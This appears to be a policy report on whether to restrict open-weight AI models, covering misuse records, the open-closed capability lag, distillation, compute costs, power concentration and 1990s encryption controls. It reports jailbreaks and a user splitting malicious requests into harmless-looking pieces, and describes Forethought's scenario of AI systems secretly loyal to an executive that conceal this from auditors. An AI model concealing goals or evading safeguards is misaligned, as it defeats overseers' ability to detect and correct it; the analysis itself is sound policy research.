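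The most clearly documented harm from open models is still the sexual imagery that Kapoor and colleagues described. In a demonstration in September 2026, the security company Mindgard bypassed the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model, and obtained bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. People also bypass the safeguards of closed models.

Misuse of open models is harder to detect, so the shortage of recorded cases does not mean that criminals avoid them. A closed service receives every request, so its staff can search for patterns and trace linked accounts. When someone runs an open model at home, the developer receives nothing, and investigators may learn of the misuse only if they seize the computer. Suppose that 100 people misuse each kind of model, and that closed developers catch 50 while the police find two of those using open models. The public record will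 then show 25 times as much misuse of closed models. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable or new, so they do not show how common misuse is.

A case from Mali shows how much depends on this visibility. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which stopped the design work, but the platform kept running because it uses local models on the service's own premises. If the consultant had also written the software with a local model, Anthropic would have had no activity to detect.

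Monitoring does not always prevent misuse. Claude refused nine of the ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spying tools, but the safeguards worked less well when the user split the work into small, harmless-looking pieces.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Critics of restriction say that evidence this thin cannot justify holding back open models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that precaution falls hardest on open developers. A closed developer can comply with a licensing scheme or an export control because it knows its customers. An open developer does not control the copies of its model but may still face liability for what strangers do with them. If speculation keeps capable models closed, everyone else has to rent them from a few firms. AI Frontiers would allow powerful open models by default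 and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures, such as controls on suppliers of dangerous materials, cannot reduce. It would accept mandatory outside testing before release if necessary.

AI Frontiers concedes that a developer may be unable to withdraw a model whose dangers emerge later, and its opponents base their reply on this point. Özcan and colleagues fear that the dangers of open weights may become clear only after a major incident, which could also turn the public against openness altogether. Holding back a harmless model for six months deprives people of its use for that time, but a dangerous model remains a danger after release for as long as the copies are useful. This favours waiting when the uncertainty is large, provided the delay produces new information.

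Good evidence also arrives slowly. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. A government that waited for such a trial before restricting a model would usually act after the weights were out. Requiring developers to prove safety first would instead set a standard that no open developer could meet with existing tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that these tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Whether the weights are published therefore depends largely on who must supply the proof.

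## How long a restriction holds

When a developer keeps a dangerous capability inside a closed service, the restriction lasts until someone offers the same capability without the restriction. Researchers estimate this period by measuring how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. The main estimates for 2026 range from four to seven months.

### How far open models lag

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best model of any kind between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models on an index of general capability that combines scores from many tests. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and counted back to the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

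This method is generous to open models, because one counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of resampled versions of the test data. If it must score higher outright, the average lag grows to six months. Epoch AI also thinks its figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, and because closed developers do not always release their best models, so the index misses some of them.

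The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best closed models from four months earlier. The second was a simulated attack on a corporate network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

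| What was measured | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

AISI's range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model AISI tested. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the simulated network it did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that was not among the best at hacking when it was new.

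These numbers show no clear trend. The lag AISI measured shrank, while the lag Epoch AI measured grew slightly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a separate finding from October 2026 that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, was six to seven months behind at hacking. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its figure, so we can't use it to estimate how long a restriction on biological knowledge would last. We also can't use it to predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

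### How a capability gets past a restriction

A restriction fails most simply when someone else develops the same capability. A restriction on American models does not bind a laboratory in Beijing, and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

A developer can also distil a rival's model, since training on its answers is much easier than working out how to produce them from scratch. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic claims that they generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach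 of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

These are Anthropic's own allegations, and it has a commercial interest in them. Lichtenberg (2026) places them in a long-running debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. If the numbers are right, the accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, which a busy legitimate customer could easily produce. That makes distillation hard to stop, though distilling a model unnoticed would be much harder if it had a few dozen approved users rather than millions of customers.

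Theft of the weights is the fastest route around a restriction, because the thief gets the whole model at once. Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that companies could soon keep out the most capable states. But a state that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret, so theft might give one more government the capability without giving it to the public.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). According to the developer's own account, *Kimi K3* (2026), the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but consistently beats the other models in the comparison. The company also claims that new design and training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, from July 2025, at turning computing power into ability. Anthropic made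 its accusation five months before K3 came out, so the accusation does not show how much distillation contributed to K3.

K3 was much further behind at hacking. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step simulated attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best American models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases and K3 in none.

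The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain this shortfall. A closed service's refusal to write attack code could leave a developer training a model on its answers with few examples to learn from. If so, refusals would delay the spread of the skills they cover.

K3 still completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The rate against a real company would probably be lower, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

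The two institutes published these results four days before Moonshot AI released the weights. They could warn people about the model but had no authority to delay a Chinese company's release.

Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run K3, so few people can run it on their own equipment, though a well-funded group could rent the chips. The wait for a comparable smaller model is only slightly longer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the leading models within a year. A restriction therefore holds longer for individuals at home than for organisations.

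### Cheaper training

Even without distillation or theft, each capability gets cheaper to reproduce. Training a model to classify the pictures in a standard test with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute falling costs to two causes. Chips improve, and the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Algorithms also improve, so training to a given standard takes fewer calculations.

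Suppose that a model with some dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train today. If better algorithms divide the requirement by g each year, a developer who starts t years later needs:

10^26 / g^t

The table shows the result for two assumed rates of improvement.

| Years later | Operations needed at 3x a year | Operations needed at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
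| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After two years, the computing requirement has fallen to a ninth at the slower rate or a thirty-sixth at the faster one. If chips also give twice as much computing power per dollar by then, a training run that once cost $100 million would cost about $5.6 million or $1.4 million.

The slower rate is roughly consistent with two models in Epoch AI's data. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released 21 months later, took about 3.3 × 10^24 and scored higher on the index. That is more than a sixfold reduction, or nearly threefold a year, though comparing two models cannot show how much of it came from better algorithms and how much from other savings such as distillation.

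A rule that applies above a fixed amount of computing power, such as 10^26 operations, covers a capability only temporarily, because a year later a developer can build the same capability with less. Lowering the threshold every year would keep the capability covered, but the rule would reach more and more developers, most of them harmless.

However, falling costs don't give everyone equally capable models. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The investment needed to reach a given performance falls, which they call the access effect, and the performance a developer gets for a given investment rises, which they call the performance effect. In their example, a large developer reaches "Capability X" first. After another round of improvement, a medium-sized company can reach it, and eventually an individual can. But the large developer has benefited from the same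 improvements, and by then it has a considerably better model.

In practice the leaders may pull further ahead than this suggests, because they have also increased their spending faster than others and keep their best algorithms secret. Their lead shrinks only where there is a ceiling on useful performance. For example, computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget improves accuracy by almost nothing and smaller developers catch up.

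Waiting therefore leaves both fears about AI in place. Potential attackers eventually get the capability that a restriction kept from them, while a few large developers have something stronger. Pilz and colleagues hope that those developers can use their stronger models for defence, by finding weaknesses in software before attackers do. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

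### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes between two things a policy can target. One is the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at any given time. These always need enormous computing clusters, so a government can keep track of them. The other is a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Policies against terrorist misuse have to restrict a fixed capability, which gets easier to obtain every year as costs fall.

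She compares this with an imaginary world in which the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

But Toner accepts that the danger is real, and she criticises supporters of open models who stop at showing that permanent restriction would fail. She proposes treating the delay as an "adaptation buffer", which starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available. Society can use the time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment or help power companies improve their security.

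The buffer can be longer than the lag between closed and open models. If researchers foresee a capability six months before the first closed model has it, and an open model matches it four months after that, the buffer is ten months. Toner would lengthen it with better forecasting and limited delays to open release.

She does not promise that this will work. Several new threats might arrive at once, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Her argument also leaves out the danger that AI systems escape human control, where she has less faith in gradual adaptation.

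### Whether a few months are worth the cost

The present lag needs almost no enforcement, because most leading developers already keep their best models closed for commercial reasons. It is harder to decide whether to force a longer one, which would require a government to stop its own developers from publishing and then persuade or pressure other governments to do the same. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University cites the history of nuclear controls to show how much effort this can take. Those controls required an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and they were somewhat enforceable only because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Bernardi and colleagues add that limits on diffusion block beneficial uses as well as harmful ones.

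The value of the extra months depends on how long the defence takes. If a software company can protect its customers within two months and already has four, more time adds little. If a new vaccine takes five years, four more months will not get it finished before the capability spreads, but they would still shorten the period of exposure. If that exposure carries a 3 per cent yearly chance of disaster, shortening it by four months avoids about one percentage point of risk, which is a lot if the disaster would kill millions. But a four-month delay on every new model also keeps legitimate users permanently four months further behind.

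Putting defences in place can also take longer than it seems. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users, so attackers could use them to find the weaknesses while users were still exposed.

### Whether China will restrict open releases

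Most of the leading open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese, so a decision by the Chinese government could lengthen the lag more than any American law. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in spring 2026, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored 140.8.

In July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging "open source and openness", and some observers took this as a commitment to open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks they read too much into it. The phrase goes back to a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed, and in the same speech Xi asked for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them. The government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so he infers that officials did not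 consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

China gains a good deal from its open models. They bring Chinese technology into workplaces around the world and may win customers for Chinese cloud services. They attract investors and talent to start-ups, which often lack the chips to serve many users themselves. They also undercut the high prices of American companies while the United States restricts chip sales to China.

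Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change this, because a dissident has to pass several layers of identity checks and surveillance to reach many Chinese citizens online, whichever model they use. He finds it more plausible that the government would act if open models made cyberattacks on Chinese interests much easier, though that evidently hasn't happened yet.

Companies may also close their models without being ordered to. Alibaba, which has published many of its Qwen models, offered the larger Qwen3-Max only through its own service. If others did the same, attackers would wait longer for an open equivalent, but only a few companies, and any parts of the state that could demand access, would control the strongest Chinese models.

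## How restricted access concentrates power

Restricting access to an AI model still leaves it available to the developer, anyone the developer approves, and any government that can compel the developer to cooperate. Critics of restriction worry about what these insiders could do with a capability that nobody else has.

### What the gatekeeper gains

Whoever controls access can exclude people. A company can cut off a customer that has become a competitor, and a government can order the company to cut off a whole country. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the British government is studying what Britain would lose without American models, partly because the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to an Anthropic model in June 2026.

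The developer that controls access to a model also has the best version of it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and that employees can use versions with few safeguards. This head start would matter much more if AI took over AI research. If research went ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

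The records of a closed service, which helped Anthropic find and ban malicious users, could equally reveal a competitor's plans or a journalist's sources.

Keeping a capability at one company also makes it easier to seize. A government that takes over the only company with a powerful model gets the model, the staff and the computers at once. If ten developers in different countries had the same capability, taking over one would not give anyone sole control.

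### Seizing power without human help

The extreme case is a coup. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that a small group or even one person could use AI to seize control of a state, even an established democracy. It considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely to try. Its argument, published in April 2025, is about AI systems far more capable than any that existed then. These systems would outperform top human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and would control robots that could replace soldiers.

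Today even a dictator depends on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them may refuse, leak or strike. This dependence spreads power through society, but a leader whose soldiers and officials were AI systems would escape it. After a coup, the leader could also replace any remaining human supporters, leaving nobody who could change sides.

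Forethought estimates that if AI systems are as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a developer could replace workers with 1 to 10 billion copies of an AI, each as capable as a person. Each copy could work 8,760 hours a year, about five times as many as a full-time employee, so together they could do the work of 5 to 50 billion employees.

Some of these systems might openly obey one leader. A president could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow presidential orders, and the army might rush them into service in a crisis without settling what they should do if an order is illegal. A better rule is hard to write because it must specify whom the robots obey when a president and a legislature disagree about what the law allows. Requiring them to always defer to a committee would allow that committee to stage a coup.

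Other systems might have hidden loyalties. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims until they can act on them, although in 2025 this deception was basic and easy to detect. In Forethought's example, a chief executive replaces the company's engineers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. Each generation passes this loyalty to the next, and eventually an army deploys one of the systems. Auditors could miss the loyalty because their own AI tools are weaker than the developer's, or because the developer withholds the training data.

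A few people might have exclusive access to capabilities that help with seizing power. They could hack an army's autonomous weapons, secretly design and build their own, or use superior political strategy to win elections and then dismantle the checks on their power. They might not have to defeat the whole army. Some past coups needed only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

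Restricting public access contributes most directly to this last danger. A president could order loyal robots whether or not the public could download the model that runs them. But exclusive access makes the other dangers worse. Outsiders with weaker AI would struggle to detect a hidden loyalty, and a leader could use the best AI to work out how to get loyal systems past the army's checks.

Forethought expects access to narrow because training costs are rising, governments may merge projects for security, and executives may keep unrestricted access that they deny to their staff. Competition had not collapsed by the summer of 2026, as Kimi K3 showed, but K3 was weakest at hacking, one of the skills that would matter most in a coup.

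The counting argument for restriction also applies to insiders. If each of ten insiders had a 1 in 1,000 chance of successfully seizing power in a given year, together they would pose a yearly risk of about 1 per cent, the same as the 10 million users in the last row of the earlier table. Nobody has measured that chance either. But adding users brings more potential attackers, while adding insiders who answer to different institutions can make it harder for any of them to succeed.

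### The intelligence curse

Power can concentrate without a coup. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies invest in ordinary people largely because they need people's labor, and that this incentive disappears if AI does the work better and more cheaply.

They compare this to the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by income tax benefits from good schools because educated people earn more, while one funded by oil mainly needs to extract and ship it. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has mineral wealth worth trillions of dollars, yet an estimated 73.5 per cent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

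Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and extracting it still requires some workers. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies and their corporate customers supplied similar shares elsewhere, they would see that as a sign that the curse had begun.

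Norway's place on that list shows that a government can depend heavily on such income and still look after its people. Norway already had a stable democracy and a well-run civil service when it found oil, and its national wealth fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen. Things other than democracy also help. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had long been under one autocrat. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

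Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists whom Drago and Laine quote on this contrast, think rulers decide how much welfare to provide based on threats to their own survival. Loyal AI systems therefore make the intelligence curse worse. An oil-rich ruler may still spend money on the public to prevent a revolt, but one with an automated army would have less reason to.

Drago and Laine write that locking down AI laboratories and centralising the technology is "the most likely way to trigger the intelligence curse". If AI replaces human labour, whoever controls the only advanced AI also controls most of the economy. They doubt that whoever held this power would later give it up, and cite the Soviet Union, where a supposedly temporary dictatorship gave Stalin the means to rule by terror.

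The alternative that Drago and Laine propose has three parts:

- *Avert* disasters with better defences, such as screening DNA orders and repairing old software, so that people have less reason to demand central control after an attack.
- *Diffuse* AI by building tools that make workers more productive and by making models cheap and easy to adapt. Small businesses could run open models themselves to keep their data from the large developers.
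- *Democratise* institutions, so that governments still serve people whose work they no longer need.

Some people favour open weights partly because competition from open models would push down the price of AI. An AI system that can do a skilled job for $20,000 a year saves an employer money, but few workers could afford one of their own.

Diffusion also has limits under the paper's own argument. The curse comes from automation, and an open-weight model can replace an accountant just as well as a closed one can. Drago and Laine accept that tools which assist workers will keep them employable only for a time. After that, people would need to own AI systems that earn money for them, and to live in a democracy strong enough to protect that ownership.

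They also accept some restrictions. They would require companies that make DNA to check their customers, and they think limiting the AI capabilities of totalitarian states reduces the danger of concentrated power.

### Howard's warning about licensing

Two years earlier, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard had objected to central control in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that strict licensing and surveillance of models would probably fail or backfire, and that they would concentrate power and could undo what society had gained from the Enlightenment. He wanted policy to balance defending society with empowering society to defend itself. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, had already argued from history that the greatest risks of a technology come from the people who control it.

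This argument becomes stronger as AI becomes more powerful. If a model is dangerous enough to justify watching everyone who might use it, the people with unrestricted access to it are dangerous too. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary tool has much less reason to fear its misuse by either terrorists or officials.

However, the argument doesn't show that releasing the model would be safer. If someone used it to design a pathogen, the pathogen could kill people no matter how many others had the same model. Licensing also doesn't have to give officials the capability they regulate. An inspector could test a model and refuse approval without being allowed to use it for anything else.

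### The charge of regulatory capture

A more common complaint is that licensing protects the companies that are already ahead. Regulatory capture happens when an industry or company bends regulation to serve its own interests. In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power should be independently audited before public launch. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026), auditors would check for dangerous capabilities in hacking, biological weapons and automated research, and whether the model could escape human control. Governments could block models that failed. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, suspected that Anthropic was a market leader that "wants to freeze the market", though he admitted that this was hard to prove.

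David Sacks made the charge more forcefully in August, Kahn reports, accusing Amodei of using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow and that would eliminate start-ups and open models. He called the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the offices that license American drivers, and predicted long queues for approval while China went ahead without the same constraints. Sacks summarized the dispute by saying that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while his critics think it is "too powerful to centralize".

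The investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker did not name his sources, so the story is weak evidence of what Amodei wants.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the cost of computing. He said open models solve only part of that problem because training and running them also takes computing power.

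Kahn agrees with Amodei that regulation doesn't have to destroy competition. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison is limited because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a leading AI model, and a city can support thousands of restaurants.

Exempting smaller training runs from audits helps small developers. If an audit costs $5 million, it adds 0.5 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 10 per cent to the cost of a $50 million one. But a growing company loses the exemption when it builds a model large enough to challenge the leaders, which is when they would most like to slow it down.

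It also does little for developers of the most capable open models. A closed model that fails its audit might pass once the developer adds filters or identity checks, but those safeguards would stop working if the weights were released. The test could therefore favour closed companies, including Anthropic, even if it was not designed to.

### Who oversees the gate

Keeping a capability from the public doesn't require leaving it with one person. Forethought thinks that sole access creates a very high risk of a coup, while public release of a dangerous capability helps terrorists and hostile states. Its compromise is to share such capabilities among several trusted institutions, and to decide separately for each one:

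| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Military research | A restricted group, with several government bodies overseeing the work |
| Hacking | People who secure critical systems first, and others later |
| AI research | The developer's employees and independent auditors |
| Strategy | The public where possible, and otherwise employees, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

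Forethought wants outsiders to have the same level of access to AI for strategy as the head of state and the company's executives. A legislature would struggle to check a president who had a newer model.

Forethought also recommends controls on insiders. Developers should require several people to approve any use of a model without safeguards. They should record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and store it in several places, so that others can detect tampering. Auditors need access to the training data and the model's internals to look for hidden loyalties. Armies should buy AI from several developers, and no single person should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Forethought would avoid merging AI development into a single national project unless necessary to reduce other risks.

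A powerful leader could remove some of these protections. Forethought replies that neither party to a contract between a company and a government can change it alone, and that many people would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. This reply is plausible for an executive who drifts into control, but less convincing when applied to a head of state who is already ignoring the courts.

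Access restrictions differ greatly in how much power they concentrate. A company that picks its own customers and hires its own auditors has almost no outside check. A regulator that must give reasons and can be overruled by a court has much less freedom to punish critics or favour friends. But courts can't detect whether a model has been secretly trained to serve someone's interests, and auditors usually can't order a company to stop, so both are needed.

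Sharing access can increase the risk of theft. If 20 institutions each held a copy of the weights and each had a 1 per cent yearly chance of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18 per cent a year. The developer could avoid most of that risk by giving the institutions access through its own service. But then the developer, or a government that controlled it, could cut the institutions off when they needed the model to investigate that developer or government.

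## The fight over encryption export controls in the 1990s

In the 1990s, the United States tried to keep foreigners from getting strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government also tried to keep its own ability to read encrypted messages. It dropped most of its export controls on encryption in January 2000. Opponents of restrictions on AI models often cite the episode as evidence that governments cannot contain software.

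The government had real reasons to worry. American intelligence agencies depended on intercepting foreign communications, and a State Department official warned that encryption could hide the plans of terrorists, drug smugglers and foreign armies. The Ninth Circuit appeals court quoted this warning in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a ruling on the controls, but added that email was easy to intercept and that encryption might give people back some of the privacy they had lost.

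### Key length

A key is a number. A key of n bits (binary digits) has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work for an attacker who has to try them all. The table shows how long a full search takes for a home computer in 2004, which could test about a million keys a second, and for a special machine from 1998, which tested about 90 billion.

| Key length | Possible keys | At 1 million keys a second | At 90 billion keys a second |
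|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,300 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^25 years | 10^20 years |

From 1992, American companies could export products with 40-bit keys fairly easily, but longer keys generally needed a licence. Browser makers therefore offered a 128-bit version at home and a 40-bit version abroad. The government later made an exception for banking, which was an early form of gated access. A foreign customer's browser could switch to 128 bits when it connected to an approved bank, and in 1999 the government extended the exception to online shops, insurers and health care companies.

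### Zimmermann and PGP

Until the end of 1996, American law classed encryption as a munition, and anyone who wanted to export it needed permission from the State Department. In 1991, a programmer named Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. In 1993, federal investigators began a criminal inquiry into whether he had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then, people around the world were using PGP.

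The rules were also hard to apply consistently. Posting encryption code on the internet counted as exporting it, unless the author kept foreigners from accessing it, but printing the same code on paper did not. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and a reader abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), officials told Peter Junger, a law professor, that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code but would need a licence to export it electronically.

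### The Clipper chip

In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed a different kind of control, a telephone chip called Clipper. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had designed it to use strong encryption, with an 80-bit key, that the government could unlock. This arrangement is called key escrow because a third party holds a copy of the key.

Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies would each store half of it. At the start of a call, the two phones set up a temporary key. The chip then sent an extra block of data containing the temporary key, locked with its permanent key. Police with legal authority could collect the two halves, unlock the block and listen to the call. To stop people from leaving the block out, the receiving chip would work only if the block contained a valid 16-bit checksum, a short number for checking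 that the block was genuine.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that the checksum was too short. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could submit random blocks until one passed, which took about 40 minutes on average. The user could then use the NSA's strong encryption with a block that the police could not use to decrypt the messages. The method was too slow for an ordinary phone call, but it showed that a determined criminal could get round the one feature that justified the chip.

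The NSA also kept Clipper's encryption method secret, so outside experts could not check it properly. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone whose calls the American government could decrypt, and few Americans wanted one either. The chip was defunct by 1996.

### Two expert reports

Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study encryption policy as a whole. Its committee included members with security clearances, who received classified briefings. In 1996 it concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the costs, even though some investigations would become harder. It recommended relaxing the export controls gradually rather than abolishing them, and making products with 56-bit keys easy to export. It also advised the government to try escrow for its own communications before promoting it to everyone else.

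Companies told the committee that they had an incentive to hide their dissatisfaction with the controls because they were at the mercy of the officials who approved their exports. The Ninth Circuit quotes the committee's account of this. Whoever controls access can discourage criticism in this way without threatening anyone.

The administration kept trying to get access to encryption keys. From the end of 1996, it let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a broader form of escrow in which private firms could hold the keys. Eleven prominent cryptographers and security experts, including Blaze, Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, examined key recovery in a 1997 paper, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*.

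Their objection was technical and held even if officials were honest. A secure system can destroy a temporary key as soon as a conversation ends, but key recovery requires someone to keep a way to recover it. That creates a second route to the message, outside the user's control. A centre that can unlock millions of people's messages is also a much better target for thieves than any one user's computer. The police wanted keys within two hours, at any time of day, without the user finding out, which left little time to check whether a request was genuine. The system would have had to do this for thousands of products and police agencies in many countries, and nobody had built anything like it securely.

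### The machine that broke DES

The 56-bit limit soon became hard to defend as well. DES, the main American encryption standard, used 56-bit keys. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost it less than $250,000. A foreign government or a large criminal group could afford one too.

Two months later, the administration announced that companies could export 56-bit products to most countries without key recovery, although a small charity could already break such products.

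### The Bernstein and Junger cases

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The government controlled the export of encryption but not of one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint that is very hard to reverse. Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to show that this distinction made no sense. It showed how to build encryption out of any suitable hash function. The code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

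The State Department told Daniel Bernstein that his encryption program, Snuffle, was a munition and that he needed a licence to publish its code or even an academic paper about it. After he sued in 1995, the department conceded that the paper did not need one.

In May 1999, three judges of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. They held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing scheme was therefore a prior restraint, meaning that people had to get official permission before they could speak. The judges objected to three features of it:

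- Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and the rules gave no more specific test.
- Officials had 90 days to decide, but the deadline disappeared if they referred the application to the president.
- An applicant could not challenge a final refusal in court.

The majority emphasised that its ruling was narrow. It did not hold that all software is speech, and it expressed no opinion on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly. The dissenting judge thought encryption code was mainly a tool, because most people who seek it want to protect their messages and have no interest in discussing how it works.

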